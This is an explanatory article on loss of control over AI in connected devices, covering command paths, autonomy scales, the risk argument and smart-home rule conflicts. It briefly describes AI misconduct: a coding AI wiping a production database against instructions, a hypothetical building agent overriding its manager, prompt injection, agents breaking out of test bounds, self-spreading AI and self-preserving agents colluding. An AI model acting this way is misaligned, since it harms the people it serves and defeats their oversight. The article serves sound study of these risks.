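# Loss of control and autonomy in AI systems placed in connected devices and the internet of things

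## Connected devices, the AI in them, and what losing control means

A connected device is a physical object with a processor and a network link that can sense its surroundings, act on them, or both. Thermostats, door locks, cameras, cars, water valves and factory machines can all be connected devices, and together such devices make up the internet of things (IoT). The largest uses are in business and industry, but connected devices are now common in homes too. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 21 per US household in 2025.

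AI increasingly decides what connected devices do. Loss of control here means the possibility that AI systems come to act across many of these devices while nobody can direct or stop what the systems do. Judging how realistic this is requires some knowledge of how a command reaches a device and where the AI sits along that path.

### How a command reaches a device

*Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an IoT device as one with at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and at least one sensor or actuator. A sensor turns something physical into data, while an actuator changes something physical, for example by sliding a bolt, opening a valve or running a heater.

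Many connected products include more than the device itself. They also need a hub or gateway in the building, an app on the owner's phone, and a backend, which is software on the maker's remote servers (its "cloud"). Fagan and colleagues contrast a television that joins the home network directly with a light bulb that needs a gateway to translate its data into network packets. They count a component as part of the product if the product would stop working without it, so a light bulb product can include a server in another country.

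When someone says "turn on my light" to a phone, the command may cross the servers of two companies before it reaches a lamp two metres away. In Google's description of devices that work with its Assistant, the phone sends the request to Google's cloud, which interprets it and sends a command to the cloud of the company that made the bulb. That company's cloud passes the command to the bulb, either directly or through a hub in the home. The bulb's new state then travels back up the chain. Google also asks makers to report changes made by hand, such as at a physical switch, so that its record of the home stays accurate.

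Commands to some products can bypass the maker's cloud. If a speaker or display in the house can reach the device locally, Google sends the command to that speaker or display, which carries it out. When a home has several speakers or displays, which one handles the command is unpredictable.

Smart-home platforms let owners write trigger-action rules, such as "turn on the light when someone is in the living room", so devices can act without a person starting each action. The sensor sends its reading to the platform, and if the reading meets the rule's condition, the platform sends a command to the actuator.

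According to Google's *Query and execute* guide, a single command can target many devices and carry different instructions for each, such as a different colour for every lamp. Most such commands run without further checks. Makers can require a check for riskier actions, such as Google's example of a PIN before the front door unlocks, but they have to build it.

Software updates come in over the same network link as commands. A command opens the lock once, while an update changes the program that controls how the lock responds to commands from then on. A maker can send an update to every unit it has sold, which lets it repair a fault in a million devices remotely but also means that one bad release could reach all of them. Updates eventually stop. Fagan and colleagues point out that makers often expect IoT products to serve for decades, while support for the software may end much sooner. A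 refrigerator can keep food cold and stay on the network for years after its last security patch, with flaws that nobody is going to fix.

### Where the AI sits

Some connected devices run a small AI model on their own processor. A factory motor, for example, may have one that detects the vibrations that precede a breakdown. These models usually do one job. *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to their training, which requires large amounts of labelled data for a particular task and produces models that often fail in a new setting. An on-device model can keep working when the internet connection drops, but a distant operator may then be unable to switch it off.

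For most of the history of the IoT, though, the intelligence has been in the maker's cloud. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, describe devices that sensed and reported while distant data centres did the analysis, so action came late or not at all. A home camera, for example, can send video to a backend that detects motion and returns clips to the owner. The maker can serve every customer with one cloud model and replace it without changing the hardware.

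Morabito and Tatipamula observe that AI models and the tools around them change within days or weeks, while vehicles, medical devices and industrial machines stay in service for years or decades. A buyer or regulator who judges a machine safe today is judging the hardware with its current model, and the hardware may well outlast several later models. They also expect decisions to move from the cloud into the devices. For example, drones that today would only observe a wildfire would predict its spread and coordinate the response. They are arguing for a way to build such systems, and most of what they describe is what they expect to happen, not machines already in use.

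The third location is outside the product altogether. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can plan, act, look at the result and act again. Such an agent can reach devices through an application programming interface (API), which is a set of commands that a platform accepts from other programs. Yu and colleagues built one, IoTGPT, on Samsung's SmartThings platform. Given the instruction "make the bedroom ready for sleep", it proceeds as follows:

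1. It fetches from SmartThings a list of the devices in the home and what each can do.
2. A language model splits the instruction into subtasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner, setting the humidifier and dimming the sleep light.
3. The model translates each subtask into commands that the platform accepts.
4. It fills in temperatures and brightness levels from what it has learned of the user's preferences.
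5. The user reviews the plan, changes it if need be, and the commands go out.

Nobody wrote a rule for bedtime here, so the agent worked out which devices the instruction called for. It can also make mistakes that a fixed rule cannot. Yu and colleagues report that language models may try to lower blinds the house does not have or set an air conditioner to a mode it lacks, so their system includes correction steps.

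The user's review and the agent's permissions each partly limit what an agent like IoTGPT can do. Permissions let a program read from a device or make it act. Review is the weaker limit, because IoTGPT's designers deliberately combined all the user's checks into one final step to save effort, and another designer could remove that step too.

### Strong and weak senses of loss of control

Writers on AI risk use "loss of control" for events of very different severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, reserves the term for the extreme end of this range, where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. It explicitly distinguishes such scenarios from present-day cases of AI doing things its users did not intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus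 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar definition and describes two ways control could be lost: people may passively cede it, or AI systems may actively undermine it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models sets a much lower threshold, covering the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrate the difference with a real incident in which a coding AI wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The European definition can cover this incident, but the stronger one cannot because people regained control easily.

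Stix and colleagues prefer to describe loss of control in degrees. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They place the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapt from a US government threshold for national-level events. The scheme is useful as vocabulary but weak as measurement. In 130 works, they found 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They used the same estimate for how severe each scenario was and how long it would persist, so both axes of their graph show the same number.

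For a lock or a fleet of cars, the loss of control that matters day to day is local. The people responsible for a system lose control of it locally when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it in time to prevent harm. Timing matters because an owner who cannot cut the power to a heater until morning has no control over it during the night.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take the local sense of losing control seriously. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A connected device spreads that loop over several machines and companies, and control is lost if any part fails, such as when a sensor misreads, a cloud service goes down or a command arrives too late. Under this definition, control also depends on who holds it and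 at what level. A householder whose app has stopped working has lost control of the smart lock, though the maker may still have it. If the householder has a metal key, they still control whether they can get indoors, which is the goal that matters to them.

They add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone is enough. This seems right, but under such a broad definition, loss of control has existed for a very long time, as Chin and colleagues accept. A case of it is therefore weak evidence for catastrophic loss of control.

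### Malfunction, attack and misalignment

An office building's heating might run at full power on a warm night while the "off" button in the manager's app does nothing. If a temperature sensor has jammed or a faulty update has broken the controller, nobody is in control. An intruder with a stolen password might instead be running the heating. Or an AI agent that manages the building might be overriding the manager because turning the heating off would interfere with meeting its target. The usual word for this last case is misalignment, which means that the AI system itself acts against the wishes of the people it is supposed to serve.

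All three look alike to the manager, but they call for different responses. A jammed sensor does not react when an engineer cuts the power. An intruder might, and so might a sufficiently capable AI system, which would also be using permissions its operators had given it.

Older industries have long dealt with malfunctions and attacks. Stix and colleagues found that loss of control in aviation can mean an aircraft departing from its intended flight path, and in defence it can mean an adversary taking over a weapon. They found that no other sector had yet considered an AI agent as the cause of the loss.

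Faults, misalignment and attacks are not always easy to tell apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This was a harmless case of misalignment, because nothing in the agent had broken and it competently pursued the wrong goal it had learned. An attack can also resemble misalignment when someone plants text that an AI agent reads and mistakes for an instruction (prompt injection). The AI then acts against its operator, but toward a goal the attacker chose.

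### The worry in five premises

The fear that AI could escape control through connected devices is easier to examine as a chain of claims:

1. AI systems get access to many connected devices.
2. They are able to use those devices for ends of their own choosing.
3. They are disposed to do so.
4. People cannot stop them in time.
5. The resulting harm is very large.

The chain fits closely with the three factors that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers necessary for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The report describes the environment in terms of how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can act through, and what it has permission to do. For devices, stopping and harm should be separate premises because both depend on physical facts, such as whether there is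 a breaker to throw and whether the actuator moves a lamp or a floodgate.

All five premises have to hold, which quickly lowers the overall probability. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets about 3% for the whole chain. At 90% each, the result is 59%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how people who differ moderately on each premise can reach very different estimates. The premises are also not independent. A more capable system is more useful, so people will give it control of more devices, and it may also be harder to stop.

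The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some sceptics who hold that AI will never have the abilities needed for loss of control, and others who hold that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The report itself found in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, partly because agents reliably failed on longer tasks. The point about longer tasks is now dated, because agents have improved since then. The report estimated that the length of task they can manage was doubling every seven months.

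Stix and colleagues argue that economic and strategic pressure will keep pushing people to give AI more access, and that malfunctions would remain even if misalignment were completely solved. Any of these malfunctions might set off a disaster. If so, serious harm could occur even if the premises about ability and disposition are false. It is harder to show that malfunctions would lead to loss of control in the strong sense. A malfunction does not actively resist repair, so something else would have to explain why people never manage to fix it.

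The available cases test different premises. Botnets, large sets of infected devices under one operator's command, are evidence about gaining access to devices and about stopping a system that spans many of them, but a human sets the goals. Smart-home rules and driverless taxis show how automated decisions spread and how fast people can halt them. Home assistants and everyday AI agents show how much access and freedom people already grant. The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents is evidence about what agents can do, and are inclined to do, outside the bounds set for them. Experiments on self-spreading AI are evidence about whether AI can spread itself and whether anyone could shut it down. No one case tests the whole chain of premises, so the same questions apply to each: who chose the goal and the action, how wide the choice was, how many devices one decision reached, and who could stop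 it and how fast.

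## How automation differs from autonomy and general agency

Automation, autonomy and general agency are separate properties, and a device can have a lot of one and almost none of another. This matters for loss of control because an unsupervised system may be able to do only its job, while one that requests approval before every step may be able to do much more once people stop checking.

### What the three terms mean

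The US Federal Aviation Administration's design guidance, *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. An autopilot fits this definition, but a pacemaker does not fit well because no person ever did its job. In *Automation in Aviation*, Gawron (2019) describes decades of complaints about such definitions and adopts one from 1991, which defines automation as any process that controls a task without human intervention. This definition covers the pacemaker, but it is broad enough to cover both a toaster and the most capable AI agent.

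Automation here has a narrower meaning: a system carries out a task using a procedure or a learned function, and someone fixed its goal and range of actions in advance. For example, a camera that recognises people uses a learned function instead of written rules for what a person looks like, but its maker decided that it would look for people and send an alert.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person choosing or approving each action. It depends on the domain, so a car can be autonomous on city streets but unable to drive itself on a farm track.

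General agency is the ability to pursue goals in unfamiliar settings by working out means that nobody listed beforehand. A person locked out of their house uses it when they borrow a neighbour's ladder to reach an open window.

A pacemaker detects the heart's electrical activity and sends a pulse when the heart misses a beat. It is highly autonomous because it does this day and night without anyone approving the pulses, but it can do almost nothing else. A chatbot that must ask for approval before each action has hardly any autonomy, even though it can work on tax forms, recipes and computer code.

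In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, goal complexity and "efficacy", which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
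| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four systems but less general than a chatbot from 2022. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and both language models are now several generations old. But the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers, because a system can drive well without being able to do unrelated tasks such as translating a poem.

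### The thermostat as an agent

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a definition to separate agents from ordinary software. They define an autonomous agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then sits idle until someone calls it again.

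A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an autonomous agent because it senses the temperature and switches the heater, which changes the temperature it senses next. They treat it as the lowest case, with one or two senses, a single action and an absurdly simple control structure. They also concede that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful as it stands.

Franklin and Graesser use "agenda" to cover both goals that a designer built in and drives that evolution gave to animals, so their definition does not separate a system with a fixed target from one that forms its own. It also does not distinguish between choosing from a fixed list of actions and inventing new ones. They list extra properties for sorting agents into smaller classes. One of these, "flexible", is the closest they come to general agency, and it means that the agent's actions are not scripted.

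Thirty years later, the meaning of "agent" is no more settled. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that people use the word for a system that calls a tool, for one that pursues a multi-step objective and for one that adapts over time. They also quote definitions from two leading AI companies. OpenAI's emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently, which is autonomy, while Anthropic's emphasizes the language model directing its own process and use of tools, which is closer to general agency.

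### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers who study how people supervise machines have long preferred a graded scale to a yes-or-no definition. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined it in 2000, and Gawron reproduces their version. In plain words, the levels are:

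1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
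10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

On this scale, an ordinary light switch is at level 1. A car's airbag is at level 10 because it fires in a fraction of a second and the driver cannot intervene. Yet an airbag has only one function, so a high level does not indicate general agency. The levels measure whether a person or the machine chooses from a set of options, not how large the set is or whether the machine can add to it.

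Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A home camera may do the first two entirely by itself and leave the last two to its owner, a difference that a single number for the whole camera would not show.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a design decision separate from the agent's capabilities. They illustrate this by describing the same agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

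At level 1 the user is an "operator", who plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, and summarises a report when asked. At level 2 the user is a "collaborator", who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At level 3 the user is a "consultant", whom the agent asks for preferences and expertise. At level 4 the user is an "approver", whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an "observer". The agent finds the literature, downloads data, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of the agent's work, but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

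Autonomy is a design decision, so it can change quickly. For example, removing the user's final review from IoTGPT would make the agent much more autonomous without making it more capable.

The upper levels may also differ less than they seem. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can earn money by itself once the user clicks "approve". It is formally at level 4 but carries much the same risk as a level 5 agent that needs no click. They also worry about users who approve everything without reading it. How people use an agent is therefore better evidence of its autonomy than its assigned level.

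### Four household systems

An ordinary thermostat turns the heater on when the room drops below, for example, 19°C, and off when the room is warm. This is automation, because the owner chose the temperature and an engineer chose the one available action. The thermostat is also autonomous, because nobody approves each action. It has no general agency, so if someone leaves a window open, the heater will burn gas all night because the thermostat cannot detect the open window or close it.

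This thermostat has almost no autonomy in another sense of the word. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes the definition in Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, where they hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own perceptions and learning. All the thermostat's knowledge came from its designer. Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous could therefore both be right, because they may be using different definitions.

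Suppose a thermostat records when people are at home and when they turn the dial, and then sets the temperature by itself. It has gained autonomy in both senses, because it now relies partly on its own observations and makes a choice that the owner used to make. Its general agency has not changed, because the output is still one temperature for one heater. But it can now go wrong in a new way, because if the family spends two weeks away in January, it may learn that nobody needs heating in the mornings.

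The robot vacuum is a harder case, but it is still automation, with a planner added. It maps rooms its engineers never saw, plans a route around the chairs and returns to its dock when the battery runs low. Planning a new route in an unfamiliar setting looks a little like general agency, but every route consists of the same few movements, and the goal is always a clean floor. If a closed door blocks the kitchen, the vacuum can wait or report an error. It cannot text someone to open the door unless its maker built in that option.

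A language model that can operate the whole house no longer fits the definition of automation. Suppose the owner goes on holiday and tells it to make the place look occupied. It might switch lamps on in a plausible order, raise the blinds each morning and play the radio at dinner time. The platform fixed the list of commands, but nobody wrote a function for deterring burglars. The model exercises general agency, within the limits of what the house can do, when it works out that these commands would serve the purpose.

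The model's autonomy depends on the setup. It has very little if an app asks the owner to confirm every change to a lamp, but a lot if the owner ticks "always allow". The permissions that a platform such as Google Home grants then determine whether the model can also control the front door lock.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that AI agents adapt, whereas older automation follows a set plan. Agents can therefore handle more varied situations, but they are often less reliable and harder to interpret. For example, an engineer can list everything a thermostat will ever do, but nobody can do this for an AI model that runs a house.

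### The argument that narrow systems cannot go rogue

A common reassurance about smart devices is that a thermostat or a vacuum cannot turn against its owner because it cannot form plans outside its task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns against building highly capable agents but endorses a version of this claim. Programs already outperform people at predicting protein structures, playing chess and finding cancer in medical images, but the paper judges such systems unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

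A chess program works with a board, pieces and legal moves. It cannot represent someone switching off the computer, so it cannot rate that as a bad outcome or search for a way to prevent it. A stronger program has the same limit because it is only better at finding chess moves. Simpler devices are even more limited. Lassiter and Bent note that a purely reactive agent, which follows condition-action rules and has no internal model of its surroundings, can act only in situations that its designers fully considered in advance.

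The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists abilities a system would need to cause a loss of control: hiding its behaviour from oversight, planning and acting autonomously in complex environments, and evading attempts to regain control. A thermostat has none of these. The argument is an objection to the second of the five premises, that AI systems are able to use devices for ends of their own choosing.

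Evidence for loss of control is limited even for general systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. One is agency, which the paper divides into autonomy, goal complexity and generality. It rates the evidence as "weakly plausible" both for agency and for loss of control overall. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. It also covers only models released up to mid-2025, and today's models are much more capable, so it offers little reassurance about a current model with free control of a home's devices. The argument that a thermostat is harmless does not depend on such studies, because it follows from how a thermostat works.

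*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cautions that narrowness makes a system safer only in the right domain, since a system expert only in hacking or persuasion would have the skills it needs to escape. The paper also warns that narrow agents with a drive to preserve themselves might collude by pooling complementary skills, or that one might find a way to build a more capable version of itself. Both possibilities seem remote for household devices. To collude with a door lock, a vacuum would need to represent the lock as a possible partner and understand what the two could gain together, which already requires a good deal of general knowledge.

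With those conditions, the argument is sound, but it shows only that a truly narrow system will not plot against anyone. Such a system may still be unsafe, and a product with a narrow purpose may run on a system that is not narrow.

#### Harm that no system chose

Narrow machines have injured people for as long as factories have used them. Gawron summarises a 1985 study by Harms-Ringdahl of Swedish injury reports involving machines with control systems. A quarter of the accidents happened while the operator was correcting a deviation, most often by freeing stuck material. In a similar analysis of robot accidents, the share was 60%. The operators were usually under pressure to keep production going and often had little information about the machine's state.

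Kjellén and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded in 1990 that accidents tend to become less frequent but more severe as plants automate (cited in Gawron). This evidence is old and comes from single machines in single buildings, but it establishes that a machine can cause serious harm without a plan if its actuator is strong enough and a person misjudges what it will do next.

A faulty update could extend that harm to every thermostat of one brand at once, even though none has an aim beyond its temperature setting. More capable software can fail in a similar way. Reid and colleagues point out that a group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe, partly because agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input.

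#### A general model behind a narrow product

A heating company might put a general-purpose language model behind its app so that customers can type "I'm a bit cold" and get a warmer room. The app looks like a thermostat to the customer, but the model can also write software, draft a convincing email in the customer's name and explain how door locks work.

Companies have good reasons to build products this way, since a general model works without the task-specific training that narrow models need. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that learning from many different tasks makes AI systems better at reasoning, and that general models may have skills nobody trained them for. So the heating company may not know everything its model can do.

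The product's permissions keep it narrow. If the model can only send a number between 5 and 30 to a heater, the worst it can do to the house is set a bad temperature, however capable it is. Suppose the company later connects the calendar, so that the heating can follow the family's plans, and then the door lock, so that it can tell when people leave. Each new connection changes what the product can do, without anyone having to retrain or re-examine the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same underlying model can have a vastly different profile depending on its tools and environment.

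Instructing a model not to do something is much less reliable than withholding permission to do it. The company can tell the model to discuss only heating, and the model will probably comply most of the time, but the instruction only affects what the model tends to do. If the model sends a command it lacks permission for, the software that enforces permissions blocks the command. This can fail too, if that software has a flaw and the model is good enough at hacking to find it.

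The harm a product can do may still be limited when it contains a general model, but the limit depends on what the model can access and how well the surrounding software restricts that access. A buyer cannot judge either from a label such as "thermostat".

### Four questions to ask of every case

The scales of autonomy deal mainly with a person's role in each decision. For connected devices, it also matters how far a decision spreads and whether anyone can undo it in time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility could improve their measure of efficacy. The following questions cover these three factors as well as autonomy and agency, and apply to each of the cases that follow.

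1. Who chose the goal and the action? The answers can differ. With an ordinary thermostat the owner chose the goal and an engineer chose the action. With the language model, the owner asked for a house that looks occupied and the model chose the lamps. With a hijacked device, an intruder chose both.

2. How wide was the choice of actions? A thermostat has two actions, on and off. A robot vacuum has countless routes made from a few movements. A language model can combine ordinary commands for purposes that nobody anticipated, and it may be able to obtain further tools. This question is the best guide to whether a case involves general agency or only automation.

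3. How many devices did one decision reach? A decision can mean a command, a software update or a choice by a shared model. One thermostat with a bad sensor chills one house, while the same error in the maker's cloud chills every customer's.

4. Who could stop it, and how fast? An off-switch is no use to someone who does not know that they need it. Practice matters too. In work by Endsley and Kiris from 1995, which Gawron cites, people's responses were most accurate under manual control and least accurate under full automation. Distance can make things worse. Franklin and Graesser remarked in 1996 that a person can usually pull the plug on a software agent but not always, because agents that move between machines on the internet may be beyond recall.

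The answers can't be combined into a single score, because a system can rate low on one question and very high on another. A faulty update to a million thermostats has enormous reach, even though it involves almost no choice of action. A language model that runs one house and asks before each command has many actions to choose from but very little reach. The update could do far more immediate damage, but an engineer who finds the fault can predict exactly what the thermostats will do next.

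## Smart-home rules that set each other off

Trigger-action rules are the simplest automation in wide use, and many platforms let owners add a condition to a rule. In an example from *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018), when the TV comes on (the trigger), a rule opens a window (the action) if the room is above 30°C (the condition).

A smart-home rule doesn't learn or plan, and anyone who reads it can predict what it will do. Prediction gets much harder when a house has dozens of rules, because one rule's action can trigger another.

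### How a heater opens a window

*A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) gives two rules that look harmless. One turns the heater on when the temperature drops below 10°C, and the other opens a window when it rises above 28°C. An owner might write the first to protect the pipes in winter and the second to air the room in July. But if the owner goes away for a week in January and nothing turns the heater off, it could warm the room past 28°C and cause the window to open.

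1. On the second night the living room falls to 9°C. The sensor reports this to the platform, which turns the heater on.
2. The heater keeps running, because the rule gives no temperature at which to turn it off.
3. By the next afternoon the room has passed 28°C, so the platform opens the window.
4. Cold air comes in, but neither rule closes the window. The house stands open, with the heater on, until someone notices.

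The platform followed both rules exactly. Whether the window opens depends on physical details that neither rule mentions, such as the heater's power and whether it has a thermostat that switches it off at 20°C. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a variant in which the cold air turns the heater back on, so the home repeatedly heats and cools itself.

Rules that set each other off can also weaken the protection that permissions give. In this house, a program with permission to control only the heater can cause the window to open, because another rule responds to the temperature. Chi and colleagues note that such interference arises even when every app has only the permissions it needs.

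*Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Celik and colleagues, 2021) describes how a burglar could exploit this by taking over the heater's app to open the window while the owner is out. In the January example, the window opens without anyone attacking the system.

### Through software and through the room

Rules can affect each other through software or through the physical surroundings. In a software interaction, the rules are linked by a device that both name. In an example from Ozmen and colleagues, one app turns on the lights when it detects smoke, and another locks the door when the lights come on. Together they lock the residents in during a fire. Because both apps name the lights, a program can find the link by comparing their code.

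In a physical interaction, devices affect each other through something like heat, light, movement or electrical power. Marghalani and colleagues describe a robot vacuum that crosses the entrance hall on its daily run. The hall's motion sensor detects it, a rule records that somebody is home, and another rule unlocks the front door. In another of their examples, an energy-saving rule turns off a smart plug at night, which cuts the power to a security camera even though no rule includes a command to turn the camera off.

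Rules can also interfere without triggering each other. Chi and colleagues sort interference between rules into seven patterns, one of which is a race between opposite commands. They built two apps that sent "on" and "off" to the same window switch at the same moment, and ran them repeatedly. In some runs the switch only turned on, in some it only turned off, and in others it did both, in either order, so the final position was unpredictable.

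Another pattern is a loop. If one rule turns the lights on below 30 lux (a measure of brightness) and another turns them off above 50, the lights may flash continuously, which can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Chi and colleagues found such a loop in a single published app. The least noticeable pattern is one rule disabling another. In their example, a rule turns off a floor lamp at bedtime to save energy, and a burglar alarm that depends on the lamp stops working.

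### How often rules are unsafe

The best-known numbers come from IFTTT ("if this, then that"), a service that connects devices and online accounts through simple rules. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) analysed all 19,323 unique rules that users had shared publicly by May 2016, including "If it gets too hot, then open the window".

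The researchers labelled each trigger and action by who could cause it and who could find out about it. A rule counted as unsafe if it let less trusted people influence something more trusted, or if it passed private information to a wider audience. One unsafe rule switched a smart plug on and off whenever anyone posted an Instagram photo from the area. To check the labels, two of the researchers independently relabelled 80 rules. They agreed fully 78% of the time and partly in the other cases.

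By this method, 49.9% of the rules were potentially unsafe. Some events had several possible labels, depending on details such as whether a motion sensor was indoors or outdoors. The share of rules that were unsafe under every combination of labels was 37.0%.

These percentages describe single rules, not combinations, and are based on a broad definition of "unsafe". When the researchers examined 200 of the flagged rules by hand, slightly more than a third seemed harmless, and only around 10% could increase the risk of physical damage. *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, a follow-up by Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), examined 732 rules that 28 people had installed and found that significantly fewer posed realistic risks than the earlier work suggested. The sample is small, but it is better evidence about real homes than a catalogue of published rules.

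Surbatovich and colleagues did not know which rules people used together, so they simulated combinations by drawing sets of 30 rules, favouring popular ones. They found an average of 1.2 to 1.7 chains per set, depending on how they drew the rules. Almost all the chains were two rules long. The averages may be too high, because the researchers assumed that any power switch could affect the temperature.

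In *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, Ding and Hu (2018) automatically checked combinations of 185 official SmartThings apps. They found 162 hidden chains, 37 of them highly risky, that could form through the physical surroundings if someone installed the right apps together. In *IoTSafe*, a later study with real devices, Ding, Hu and Cheng (2021) confirmed 39 of 130 potential physical interactions.

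All of these studies are at least five years old, and their figures describe what rules could do, not actual accidents. They suggest that people can easily create chains by mistake, but that most possible chains never occur in a given home.

### How checkers find conflicts

HomeGuard, built by Chi and colleagues, checks SmartThings apps when the owner installs them. It uses symbolic execution, which follows every path through an app's code with symbols in place of actual sensor readings, to extract each rule's trigger (T), condition (C) and action (A).

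HomeGuard then compares the rules in pairs. Rule 1 can set off rule 2 if rule 1's action triggers rule 2 and both rules' conditions can be true at once. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of requirements, looks for a situation where this happens. If one rule runs only between midnight and 6 a.m. and the other only at lunchtime, no such situation exists and the pair is safe. If the solver finds one, HomeGuard shows the owner the problem, and the owner can keep the new app, delete it or change its settings.

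The owner decides what to do about an interaction because some interactions are useful. A rule that unlocks the front door when there is smoke should override one that keeps it locked while everyone is out. Chi and colleagues suspect that no algorithm could separate wanted from unwanted interactions in every case.

Another approach starts from the outcomes that must never happen. Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *IotSan*, use model checking, which explores the states a system can reach and looks for events that lead to an unsafe one. Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, write ten safety policies for a home in formal logic. One of them is:

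□(HomeMode = Away → Window = Closed)

The box means "at all times", so the policy requires the window to be closed whenever the home is in "away" mode. The heater example violates this policy, and a checker that monitors the window would detect the violation without having to trace it to the heater. But someone has to think of each policy beforehand.

### Why physical effects are hard to find

A heater's app contains a command to turn on the heater, but its code doesn't include the fact that heaters warm rooms. A tool that checks how rules interact therefore needs a separate description of how each device affects its surroundings. HomeGuard uses a table that records whether each command raises, lowers or doesn't affect properties such as temperature and brightness, but not by how much.

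Ozmen and colleagues show why a checker needs to account for the strength of a device's physical effects. A checker may warn that an oven will trigger the window rule when the oven's heat is too weak to do so, or it may miss the movement of a robot vacuum. Whether a portable heater triggers a rule can also change when someone carries it to the other side of the room.

To solve this, the researchers measured the effects in a real house with 14 actuators, six sensors and 39 apps. They recorded how each actuator changed the sensor readings, which took about 30 minutes per actuator, and built a physical model from the results. Using the model, they found 16 violations of their safety policies, and they reproduced all 16 in the house. Earlier methods found only two of these and raised 18 false alarms. The researchers tested only one house and chose the policies themselves, but the improvement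 over earlier methods is large.

In 2026, Marghalani and colleagues asked whether language models could do this checking instead. They placed 203 rules, based on public examples, in 70 simulated apartments, where 88 of the rules conflicted with another rule. They tested several checkers, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. In some tests, Claude also received a map of the apartment showing where each device was and what it physically affected.

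| Method | Conflicting rules found (of 88) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional checker, rule text only | 38 | 14 |
| Claude, rule text only | 42 | 14 |
| Claude, rule text and seven worked examples | 53 | 19 |
| Claude, with map | 70 | 20 |
| Claude, with map and seven worked examples | 79 | 0 |

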